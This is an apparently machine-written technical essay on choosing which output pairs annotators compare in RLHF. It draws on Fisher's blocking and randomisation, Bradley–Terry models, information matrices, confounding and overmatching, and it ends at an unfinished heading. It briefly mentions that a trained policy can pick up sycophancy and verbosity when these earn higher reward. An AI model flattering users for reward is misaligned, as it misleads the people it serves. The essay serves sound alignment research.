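# Blocking and matching: choosing which outputs people compare in reinforcement learning from human feedback

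## Background: preference comparisons, blocks and matched pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of its outputs. An annotator sees two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and chooses the better one. Engineers gather many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to train the original system. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than they can define it.

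Someone has to decide which two outputs a person will compare. Statisticians have studied decisions of this kind since the 1920s, at first for farm trials, and two of their methods apply here. Blocking means comparing things only within groups that share some feature. Matching means pairing things that are alike in everything except the feature under study.

### From choices to scores to behaviour

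Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side. A policy (the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs or actions) played Atari games or moved a simulated robot. A selection procedure drew pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting behaviour and sent them to a person, who marked one clip as better, called them equal or declared them impossible to compare. A reward model, a neural network that gives each output a score, adjusted its scores to fit all the choices so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm kept changing the policy to raise its predicted score, and the changed policy supplied new clips.

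The reward model is needed because people give feedback too slowly to train the agent directly. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair, and the agent needs thousands of hours of practice. With a reward model scoring everything else, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

With language models, the pair is usually two answers to the same prompt. In the usual interface, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one answer, and engineers commonly keep only which answer won. Teams try to use answers from the model family they are training, because different models write differently. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, so a design that gets the same precision from fewer pairs saves money.

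A formula links the choices to the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

This is the logistic function of the score gap. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preference, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by penalising it, for each pair, by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. At a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if they pick the other. Christiano and colleagues treated 10% of choices as coin tosses, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when one clip is plainly better.

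The formula predates its name. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who seems to have proposed it first, in 1929, for chess players. In Bradley's notation, each item has a positive "worth", and its chance of winning is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. The score is the natural logarithm of the worth, so a gap of 1 in score means that one item has about 2.7 times the worth of the other.

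Applying a formula for chess players to written answers requires assumptions, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The assumptions are that each answer has a fixed true score, that each annotator perceives that score with a personal error, and that the difference between the two errors in a pair follows a logistic distribution. Comparisons are also much sparser in reward modelling. A public arena that ranks chatbots had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, whereas a given answer in reward modelling typically appears in only one. One comparison is not enough to determine an answer's score, so the reward model has to compute scores from features that many answers share. The choice of pairs therefore matters more, because the model can learn to give higher scores for any feature that regularly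 accompanies the winning answer.

### Blocks, pairs and randomisation in field trials

Blocking comes from agriculture, where it was a response to uneven soil. The statistician Ronald Fisher joined Rothamsted Experimental Station, an English farm research institute, in 1919. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, dates Fisher's principles of blocking and randomisation to 1925. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, recalled a trial on an acre of wheat that looked uniform and received the same treatment throughout. Yields still ranged from about 27 bushels in the poorest areas to about 37 in the richest. If a researcher had sown one variety on the poor ground and another on the rich, the difference in yield would have come mostly from the soil.

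Soil fertility is a nuisance variable in this experiment, meaning that it affects the result but is not what the experimenter wants to measure. Fisher dealt with it by dividing the land into blocks, each small enough for its soil to be fairly even, and growing every variety once in each block. Good soil then benefits all the varieties in a block alike, so it does not affect comparisons between them.

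Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, measured the gain from blocking. He took the recorded yields of 20 strips of mangolds, a root crop, all grown under the same treatment, and assigned five imaginary treatments to them by shuffling cards. He then repeated the assignment, but required each treatment to appear once in each of four blocks of five neighbouring strips. The leftover variance, which makes treatments harder to compare, fell to about 55% of its previous value. Speed points out that Fisher had apparently not yet had the chance to run an experiment of his own design at Rothamsted.

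A matched pair is a block of size two. In *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher took his example from Charles Darwin, who had grown 15 cross-fertilised maize plants, each paired with a self-fertilised plant that had germinated at the same time and stood in the same pot. The crossed plants were 2.6 inches taller on average, a difference that was only just significant by the usual test. Fisher noted that the two plants in a pair had to share their conditions, but that conditions could vary widely between pairs without making the comparison less precise. By the same reasoning, an annotator can compare two answers about tax law and then compare two poems, as long as no pair contains one of each.

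Matching deals only with the differences that an experimenter has thought of. Fisher judged that Darwin's one flaw was not randomising, that is, not letting chance decide, separately for each pair, which plant took which site. Suppose that every crossed plant had stood on the west side of its pot and that the west side got better light. The light would have helped the crossed plants in all 15 pairs, and no one could have detected this from the measurements. A nuisance variable that lines up in this way with what is being compared is a confound. RLHF compares quality, so a confound there is a nuisance variable that is correlated with quality in the pairs that annotators see, so that the two effects mix. A coin toss for each pair breaks the alignment on average and makes the remaining errors measurable. In a later note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher wrote that experimenters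 had somewhat confused two aims, precision and a valid estimate of error. Blocking mainly improves precision, and randomisation makes the estimate of error valid.

*Randomized block designs*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, summarizes this as "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." The University of Texas course notes *Randomized Complete Block Designs* add that when experimenters can measure a variable but cannot control it, they can adjust for it in the analysis.

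A Scottish trial of 1930 went badly wrong without these precautions, despite its size. *The Power of Twins*, an essay on the trial, quotes the statistician William Gosset, who wrote as "Student". Schools in Lanarkshire gave milk to 10,000 children for four months and kept another 10,000 as controls. Teachers picked the groups by ballot or by alphabet, but then swapped children if a group looked too well fed or too thin. The controls started the trial ahead by about three months' growth in weight and four months' in height. Gosset thought this was probably because teachers had unconsciously steered the milk towards poorer children. To compare raw with pasteurised milk, he proposed using identical twins and tossing a coin to decide which twin drank which. He claimed that 50 pairs would be more reliable than the 20,000 children.

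The essay's calculation gives 143 twin pairs, compared with 5,564 unrelated children in each of two groups, so using twins reduces the number of children needed by about 97%. That figure is rough because it is based on how much children differ in height, while the trial measured how much they grew, but twins would certainly reduce the number needed.

### How much pairing saves

The arithmetic behind the twins is short. Suppose that each of two outputs receives a numerical rating with variance σ², and that the ratings within a pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their difference is

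Var(A − B) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Each σ² is the variation in one rating, and the term 2ρσ² takes away the variation that the two ratings share. Averaging over n independent pairs divides the result by n. To bring the variance of the average down to some target v, a designer therefore needs

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / v

pairs. With σ = 1 and a target standard error of 0.1 (so v = 0.01), uncorrelated ratings require 200 pairs. A correlation of 0.5 halves that to 100, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to 20. The formula also runs the other way: if pairing somehow made the ratings negatively correlated, it would raise the number needed.

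People who test language models rely on the same result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question on a shared set of questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models, which makes their scores correlate. It calls the resulting reduction in variance "free". *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the paired variance can fall to zero if the scores are perfectly correlated. For human ratings, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves that an unpaired design with L ratings per system has a variance larger by 2/L times the covariance, which is the formula above in another form. Its data also show the larger variance. The advantage of pairing shrank when the researchers supplemented human ratings with an automatic metric. Such metrics usually tracked people's ratings of single outputs better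 than the difference in ratings between two outputs.

Annotators in RLHF mostly report choices rather than ratings. The formula can be extended to choices with a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which Bradley describes. Each item produces a sensation that is normally distributed around the item's true position, and the person reports which sensation was stronger. The chance of preferring the better item then depends on the true gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference, √(2σ²(1 − ρ)). If the true gap equals σ, people pick the better item 76% of the time when the sensations are uncorrelated and 84% of the time when their correlation is 0.5. Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry give very similar results in practice, so under either model, choices are more consistent when the two outputs share their sources of error. This holds only if matching doesn't shrink the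 quality gap. Two outputs that are alike in most respects may also be nearly equal in quality, and then part of the gain disappears.

### A comparison is already a block

Two outputs that an annotator compares form a block of size two, even if the designer didn't think of them as one. Bradley notes that earlier statisticians had treated paired comparisons as incomplete block designs. They are incomplete because each block holds only two of the items under study, whereas Fisher's blocks held all five treatments. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper uses the term in its title, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* gives as "The rank analysis of incomplete block designs".

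Anything that adds equally to both scores therefore cancels. If the scores are a + c and b + c, where c is the part both outputs share, the gap is (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b. For example, if a hard question lowers both answers by five points, scores of 3 and 2 become −2 and −3, and the chance that the first answer is preferred stays at 73%. An annotator who is equally generous to both outputs has no effect either. For the same reason, the choices don't determine the overall level of the scores, so Christiano and colleagues set their average to zero.

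Comparing two answers side by side cancels only additive effects, which shift both scores by the same amount. If a question is so technical that the annotator can hardly tell a good answer from a bad one, the gap between the scores shrinks, and the comparison does not correct for this.

Because of this cancellation, choices provide no information about the effect of a variable that is always equal within a pair. If the two answers in every pair have the same length, no number of labels will show whether people prefer longer answers.

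### What an unequal variable can do

When one annotator compares both outputs in one sitting, the annotator and the time are the same for both without any extra work. Most language-model projects also use the same prompt for both outputs. The designer then has to decide which other variables to match, such as topic, how far the task has progressed, length or writing style. A difference in any of these can do harm in three ways.

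A difference in formatting between two answers can add noise to the labels. Suppose annotators like bullet points as much as one point of score. In a set of pairs with a true gap of 1, the bullet points appear at random in either the better or the worse answer. The apparent gap is then 2 in half the pairs and 0 in the other half, so the better answer wins 69% of the time instead of 73%. The labels are somewhat less informative, but collecting more of them makes up for this.

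It can also produce bias. If the better answer always has the bullet points, it wins 88% of the time, and the engineers cannot tell from the choices alone how much of that margin comes from formatting. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, just as adding more children would not have fixed the Lanarkshire trial while teachers kept swapping them. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) among the known biases in preference data, and warns that they easily pass into the final model. This happens in the last step of RLHF, when the policy is trained to raise its score. If length or formatting earns a higher score, the policy will produce more of it.

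Finally, a variable that differs between two outputs can make them harder to compare, even when it favours neither. Bradley became interested in paired comparisons through tests of taste and smell, where people judge more easily with few samples. He found that his model usually fitted such data well. Where it did not, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and tasters may have judged by that. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their environments at will, so the two clips in a pair generally began from different situations. They acknowledge that this complicates the interpretation of people's choices. They also dropped the pairs that people called incomparable, so the time spent viewing those pairs produced no labels. Their agents nevertheless learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, so the extra difficulty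 was manageable, at least for short clips of simple behaviour.

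## Deciding which variables to hold fixed

When designers match on a variable, they also prevent the reward model from learning about it, because people's choices carry no information about a variable that is always equal within a pair. This loss can be harmless or can distort the trained policy, depending on how the variable comes to affect people's choices and whether the policy can change its value.

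### What a set of pairs can determine

Suppose that the reward model computes a score as a weighted sum of features. Write φ(A) for the list of output A's feature values, such as its number of correct facts and its length, and θ for the list of weights. The score is θ·φ(A), each weight times its feature, added up. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap

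θ·φ(A) − θ·φ(B) = θ·x, where x = φ(A) − φ(B).

The choice therefore bears on the weights only through x, the difference in features. The information matrix adds up what all the pairs contribute:

I(θ) = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

Here x xᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when annotators are equally likely to pick either output. It falls to about 0.05 when they pick the same output 95% of the time, because a predictable choice adds little information. With enough pairs, the inverse of the matrix gives the variances of the estimated weights. For example, if 400 pairs each differ by one unit in a single feature and p is close to 0.5 for each pair, the entry for that feature is 400 × 0.25 = 100, and the standard error of its weight is 1/√100 = 0.1.

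With two features, facts and length, write f and l for their differences within a pair. Each pair contributes f² and l² on the diagonal of the table and f·l in the other two places, all multiplied by p(1 − p). Much then depends on how the designer pairs the answers:

- If both answers have the same length in every pair, l is always 0, and so are the whole row and column for length. The matrix has no inverse, and no number of labels will determine the weight on length, which is then not identified. The weight on facts is still identified.
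- If the answer with more facts is always longer in exact proportion, then l = f in suitable units and all four entries are equal. Again there is no inverse. The labels determine the sum of the two weights but not how it splits, so a weight of 1 on facts and 0 on length fits exactly as well as 0 and 1.
- If length varies independently of facts, the f·l entries cancel out on average and both weights are identified.

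Matching on length prevents the weight on length from being confused with the weight on another feature, but the comparisons then can't be used to estimate the length weight. In real data, the differences in two features are usually partly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with no correlation. This factor is 1.1 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5.3 at 0.9.

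The matrix also matters for the trained policy. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. They proved upper and lower bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through a single information matrix. But the proof excludes by assumption any direction that no available pair can identify, so the bounds don't cover a feature that is equal throughout the candidate pool.

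### Not identified is different from irrelevant

If a variable's row in the information matrix is all zeros, every weight on that variable, not just zero, fits the labels equally well. Matching all pairs on length therefore gives a designer no reason to expect a reward model that ignores length.

In a simple weighted sum, training would leave the matched feature's weight where it started, because each update is a multiple of x and x is zero for that feature. But a neural reward model computes all its features with shared parameters, so learning about one can change its response to another. Suppose it learns from length-matched pairs that concrete examples are good, and represents this with an internal signal that grows with each example. Longer answers have room for more examples, so the score may keep rising with length far beyond anything the annotators saw. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth,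 Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews this underdetermination and stresses that a larger sample does not fix it, because many reward functions explain the same choices and a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

To teach a reward model that a feature is irrelevant, the designer has to show it pairs that differ in that feature alone, with labels that come out even. Annotators can mark such a pair as a tie, or many annotators can split evenly between the two outputs. Either way the model pays the same average penalty,

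−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the score gap and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and to 1.13 at a gap of 2. These pairs are also efficient: a true toss-up has p(1 − p) = 0.25, the highest value possible, so each one says as much about the unwanted weight as a pair with that difference can.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models with this penalty on pairs made by a language model. In their main version, they attached two existing answers to an unrelated question, so neither was useful, and labelled the pair a tie. In other versions, they paraphrased an answer, or rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's substance while keeping its own style. Every version with ties did better than the version without them on a standard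 benchmark and on one that rewords inputs without changing their meaning.

The result supports using tie pairs, with some reservations. A rule assigned the ties, not people, so the reward model learned an indifference that its designers had assumed. A paraphrase can also change the substance by accident, as Srivastava and colleagues warn, which makes the tie label wrong. With real annotators, an even split may mean that nobody cares about bullet points, or that half the annotators like them and half dislike them. The average weight is zero in both cases, but in the second no single policy will please everyone.

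### When a missing weight does no harm

Some unidentified quantities have no effect on the trained policy. In the last step of RLHF, engineers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this step. Write r(q, A) for the score of answer A to prompt q, π₀ for the reference policy and β for the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives answer A the probability

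π*(A | q) = π₀(A | q) · exp(r(q, A)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Now add a constant b(q) to the score of every answer to this prompt. The numerator grows by a factor of exp(b(q)/β), Z(q) grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. With β = 1 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, scores of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Scores of 6 and 5 give the same probabilities.

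Comparisons between answers to the same prompt give no information about b(q), but training the policy doesn't require it. How the policy should answer a question about tax law or a request for a poem doesn't depend on which kind of prompt deserves higher scores overall.

This holds only for effects that are the same for all answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that features of the prompt rarely affect all answers equally. In their example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so the value of conciseness depends on the task. A reward model can still learn this from same-prompt pairs, provided that the dataset includes both summaries and stories and that the two answers in a pair differ in conciseness. In practice, this means fixing the prompt within each pair and varying it widely between pairs,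 just as growing conditions could differ between Darwin's pairs of maize plants.

The cancellation fails for anything that can differ between two answers to one prompt. Dividing the formula for answer A by the one for answer B gives

π*(A | q) / π*(B | q) = [π₀(A | q) / π₀(B | q)] · exp((r(q, A) − r(q, B))/β).

Suppose the two answers in every pair had identical formatting, so annotators never expressed a preference about bullet points, but the reward model ended up with an arbitrary weight of 0.2 in favour of them. With β = 0.1, the probability of an answer with bullet points, relative to the same answer without them, rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

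So a missing weight matters when the policy can choose the value of the variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly distinguish features determined by the prompt alone, such as topic and type of task, from features of the response, such as correctness, style and length. This distinction is less clear for agents that act over many steps, because an agent doesn't choose its starting task but its actions determine which stage it reaches.

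### How a variable comes to affect the choice

A missing weight is a problem only if the designer has a view on what it should be, and that view depends on the variable's causal role.

- *Pure nuisance.* The variable changes people's choices, but the designer doesn't want the policy to pursue it. The side of the screen on which an answer appears is an example.
- *Common cause.* The variable affects both what the outputs contain and how people judge them. Topic is an example.
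- *Part of quality.* The variable is something that the designer wants to reward, such as factual correctness.
- *Mixed.* The variable carries some quality and some nuisance. Length is the standard case.

An aspect of quality has to vary within pairs for the labels to provide any information about it. Using the same prompt for both outputs does not fully control for common causes.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts and lay people who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. If the reward model is given no information about who is judging, it can learn that technical answers are good for everyone rather than for experts. Fixing the prompt removes any effect that raises or lowers both answers' scores equally, but it doesn't remove the effect of expertise, which changes how much a reader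 values jargon. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both the answers people get and how they judge them. This kind of confounding occurs in RLHF data whenever the judges' circumstances are correlated with a feature of the answers.

The remedy depends on overlap. The data must contain every relevant combination, such as experts judging plain answers and lay people judging technical ones, so that there is something to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Anthropic's public set of comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Each group had mostly seen its own kind of prompt, so the researchers used synthetic labels to fill in how each would have judged the other's. They then varied how often a prompt matched the judge's objective. When it always matched, three reward models all scored just below 55% on prompts of the other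 kind, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched examples. Two models inspired by causal inference did better than the basic one when there was some overlap, but neither could make up for having none.

Correlated features cause a milder form of the same problem. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and set the true reward to one quarter of the first rating plus three quarters of the second. They trained reward models on subsets with different correlations between the two ratings, then tested them on pairs where the correlation was negative.

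| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs barely changes, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The last column somewhat overstates the effect of the correlation. Even the model trained on uncorrelated ratings lost about five points on the new pairs, which suggests that those pairs were harder and that the correlation accounts for about the other five. The third row is closest to ordinary practice, since the full dataset had a correlation of 0.63.

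Matching deliberately violates overlap. If both answers always have the same length, no pair contains one long answer and one short one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend the opposite for features that might matter, controlling them to produce combinations that are missing from natural data.

### Adjusting for a common cause after the fact

If nobody controlled a common cause when collecting the pairs, an analyst can try to adjust for it. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, do this with a version of DPO. They want to know which answer people would prefer if someone had assigned the prompt and the two answers from outside, so that the common cause had no say in what people saw. Write L for the label, q for the prompt, A and B for the answers and u for a value of the common cause. If u accounts for all the confounding,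 the standard adjustment is

P(L | do(q, A, B)) = Σ P(L | q, A, B, u) · P(u), summed over u.

The term do(q, A, B) stands for that outside assignment. The formula computes the preference separately for each value of u, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that value is overall rather than among people who saw this pair.

Le and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's comparisons, where u is the instruction to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, and to a set of Reddit answers, where u is one of 18 communities. Their training procedure inserts each value of u into the prompt in turn, computes the usual DPO loss and averages the results. This doubles the computation for Anthropic's data and would multiply it by 18 for Reddit's, so for Reddit they sampled four communities at a time.

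Their method predicted the preferred answer more often than ordinary DPO did with all three language models they tried, by 3 to 6 percentage points on Reddit data and 1 to 3 on Anthropic's. But the reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of about 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points for each figure. The smaller gains could be chance. When an AI judge compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets, the method had the best average in five of six settings. In the sixth, the largest model on Anthropic's data, it did worse than ordinary DPO.

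The procedure also departs from the formula, which requires the judgements that people with a different objective would have made about the same pair. Nobody collected those judgements in Anthropic's data, so the procedure reuses the original label under every value of u. In effect, the model learns to prefer the same answer whatever objective the prompt names. That is reasonable if the objective should not matter, but it assumes the missing judgements would have matched the original label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's failure at zero overlap involves the same missing judgements. A designer who can still collect data would do better to have some annotators judge each kind of prompt under the other objective.

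Le and colleagues also warn against adjusting for variables that arise after the annotator has seen the pair, because conditioning on them can create associations that weren't there before. The annotator's stated confidence would be one such variable. Confidence depends on both the answers and the annotator, so dropping all low-confidence pairs to clean the data can distort the picture of what people prefer.

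### Overmatching

Common causes are a reason to hold more variables fixed, but epidemiologists have long known that researchers can also hold too many fixed. In a case-control study, they compare people who have a disease (the cases) with healthy people (the controls) and ask whether the cases had more exposure to a suspected cause. *Removal of radiation dose response effects* (Marsh, Hutton and Binks, 2002) describes a matched study of this kind among workers at Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing site in England. Earlier studies that followed the workforce over time had found a significant association between radiation dose and leukaemia. The matched study contradicted them. After examining how the matching factors related to dose, Marsh and colleagues suggested overmatching as a cause of the disagreement. If controls are matched to cases on factors that go along with dose, they will tend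 to have had similar doses too, which leaves little difference to link with the disease.

Researchers can count how much contrast matching removes. In a British study of natural radiation and childhood cancer, children were matched approximately on place of birth. According to the UK Health Protection Agency's *Report of a Record-Based Case-Control Study of Natural Background Radiation*, only 52% of cases then had an estimated gamma-ray dose rate different from that of their controls, because the estimate came from the district where the mother lived. For radon the figure was over 95%. Sets with no difference in exposure can't help estimate its effect, so matching made almost half the sets unusable for gamma rays but very few for radon. A designer can do the same count on preference pairs before paying for any labels, by checking how many matched pairs still differ in each feature of interest.

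*Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, explains that matching prevents confounding in cohort studies, where researchers match people as they enter and then wait for outcomes. In case-control studies, where researchers start from the outcome, matching cannot remove confounding and may add selection bias. Preference pairs are like cohort studies in this respect, as long as the designer builds the pairs before anyone labels them. But as in case-control studies, matching still loses contrast and can block part of the effect one wants to measure.

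This second danger arises when the matched variable lies on the path from cause to effect. Matching on it can make the effect look larger or smaller. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. In their simulation, education reduced smoking, which raises the risk of cancer, but increased the risk by other routes. Overall, more education raised the risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points, because it removed the only path by which education lowered the risk. Matching on smoking would block the same path.

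Length can be on such a path. Suppose the content of an extra example adds 0.5 points to an answer's score, but its 50 words subtract 0.2 because annotators dislike the added length. Adding the example then raises the score by 0.3. In a pair matched on length, the other answer has to fill those 50 words with something. If it uses padding, the gap is 0.5, so the reward model overvalues examples and doesn't learn that annotators dislike the added length. The policy may then add far more examples than people want. If annotators instead like the added length by 0.2 points, the full effect is 0.7 and the same pair understates it. If the other answer uses an equally good example, the gap is zero and the pair doesn't show whether adding an example is worthwhile.

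Lamparth and colleagues describe length in much the same way. Longer answers can be more complete, which people have reason to want, but length also goes along with hedging and flattery. They distinguish two ways to overcorrect for it. A correction may simply be too large, and then scaling it down helps. Or it may remove a part of the feature that carried real information, and then scaling generally does not help. Matching every pair on length risks the latter. (The opposite approach, a penalty on length, has its own dangers, since it can push the policy towards a different bias.)

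Matching is also harder to undo than adjustment. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, notes that analysts in case-control research can easily repair an inappropriate adjustment, whereas overmatching is part of the data. A team that has recorded the length of unmatched answers can fit the reward model with and without a correction for length and compare the two, but a team that collected only pairs matched on length has to buy new labels first.

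### The labels do not reveal the roles

All this advice assumes that the designer knows each variable's role, which can't be learned from preference data alone. Suppose one group of annotators likes long answers and another likes detailed answers, regardless of length. If the longer answer is always the more detailed one in the pairs shown, both groups produce the same labels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that preference data at best partly identify the causal roles of features, and that telling those roles apart requires interventions, trusted labels or extra assumptions. Le and colleagues use knowledge of how the data were collected to choose their common causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a model that must find the relevant features by itself may pick out spurious ones.

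Experiments answer part of the question. A designer can pad some answers without adding content, shorten others without losing any, and see which ones annotators choose. That would separate the two imagined groups, but the designer would still have to decide what to reward. Even if an experiment showed beyond doubt that flattery causes people to prefer an answer, the designer could still want a policy that doesn't flatter. Whether a variable is a nuisance is partly a decision about what the policy is for, so it is best to write that decision down before the labels come in.

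### Choosing a treatment

A designer has four options for each variable. *Fixing* it means making it equal within every pair. *Varying it on purpose* means choosing pairs so that it differs, including cases where the worse answer has more of it. *Randomising* it means assigning its values to the answers at random. *Adjusting* for it means letting it differ, recording it and accounting for it when fitting the reward model. Some variables need a combination of these.

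The designer should first ask whether the policy can change the variable. If it can't, holding the variable fixed within each pair removes noise and is usually safe, as long as the pairs together cover the values that will come up in use. If the policy can change the variable, fixing it in every pair leaves the policy's behaviour on it to chance, so it has to differ in at least some pairs. This applies even when the variable doesn't affect quality, because the labels can't show that it is irrelevant unless some pairs differ in it. The designer can ignore a variable that affects neither the outputs nor people's choices.

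The choice also depends on what is feasible. A program can add or remove bullet points without changing the words, so the designer can assign them to answers at random. Doubling an answer's length changes what it says, so the designer needs to vary length deliberately and adjust for it. Tone varies with topic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that work-related questions naturally get formal answers, so the designer needs both formal and informal answers to the same work-related question to learn about tone.

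If annotators don't see the name of the source model (the model that wrote an answer), it affects their choices only through the text, but it affects many features of the text at once. If a strong model is always compared with a weak one, every feature typical of the strong model's answers correlates with quality, including features no one thought to record. Taking both answers from the model in training avoids this. If a project needs several models, each should be paired with many of the others and also with itself.

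The defaults below follow from these considerations. "Fix" always refers to the two outputs within a pair.

| Variable | Role | Does the policy control it? | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Common cause | No | Fix; use many different prompts |
| Topic | Common cause | No | Fix; cover all topics expected in use |
| Task phase | Common cause, and partly quality, since progress counts | Partly | Fix in most pairs; vary on purpose in some |
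| Length | Mixed | Yes | Vary on purpose and adjust |
| Formatting | Mostly nuisance; quality where it helps the reader | Yes | Randomise; include pairs that differ in nothing else |
| Tone | Mixed; the best tone depends on the prompt | Yes | Vary on purpose within each topic |
| Source model | Cause of many features at once | No | Fix to the model in training; otherwise randomise the pairings |

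## Prompt and topic: comparing answers to the same question or to different ones

Preference datasets usually pair answers to the same prompt, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with labels from more than 6,400 people, two different models answered each prompt, and three to five people judged each pair.

When two answers respond to the same prompt, neither loses because its question was harder. The annotator needs to know about only one subject and can judge both answers against the same user's aim. They also have only one prompt to read, which saves time when the prompt is a long conversation.

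When two answers respond to different prompts, it is less clear what the annotator should judge. Suppose one answer correctly names the capital of France and the other gets most of a hard tax question right. An annotator could prefer the first because it has no errors, or the second because it helped its user more. Unless the instructions specify which standard to use, the labels will mix the two.

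The drawback is that two answers from one model to the same prompt are often very similar. Annotators then choose almost at random, and the reward model can learn about only the few features that differ between the answers.

### The argument for crossing prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that nothing in the Bradley–Terry model requires a shared prompt. A reward model computes a score from the features of a prompt and its answer together, so it can compare any two such combinations. They assume that an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability

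1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the size of the true score gap and β is the annotator's skill. At β = 0 the labels are coin tosses, and as β grows they approach perfection.

In their main example, a model's answers to one prompt have normally distributed scores with variance σ². They report that the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 84.3% as β²σ² goes from 1 to 10. More varied answers therefore help in the same way as more skilled annotators. (The figures are four or five points too low for the model as they define it. The gap between two independent scores has variance 2σ², which gives 72.5% and 88.3%. The published figures correspond to a gap with variance σ².)

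Crossing prompts is a way to get more variety. Split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average, and let the prompt averages have variance τ². Two answers to the same prompt share the average, so it cancels. For answers to different prompts it doesn't:

- same prompt: the gap has variance 2σ²
- different prompts: the gap has variance 2(σ² + τ²)

With σ = τ = β = 1, moving from same-prompt to cross-prompt comparisons increases the average gap from 1.13 to 1.60 and the share of correct labels from 72.5% to 77.8%. Sun and colleagues proved that when scores are normally distributed, the average gap is never smaller across prompts than within one. They also proved that the share of correct labels is never lower. This second result holds under somewhat broader conditions: the scores for each prompt must follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape,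 differing only in centre and spread, and accuracy must rise with the gap at a diminishing rate.

The experiments included more than 12,000 runs and used six base models and two of Anthropic's datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. In the main comparison, each reward model learned from 40,000 labels and then picked one of 500 answers to each test prompt. Reward models trained on random pairs of answers to different prompts picked better answers than those trained on random pairs of answers to the same prompt.

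To find out why, the researchers used ten scored answers per prompt to build two sets of same-prompt pairs, one pairing the two middle-ranked answers and the other pairing the best with the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairing answers across prompts helped a great deal. With the best-and-worst pairs, most of that advantage disappeared. Random same-prompt pairs had an average score gap close to that of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary sampling may produce many pairs whose answers are too similar.

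### Letting a program choose the pairs

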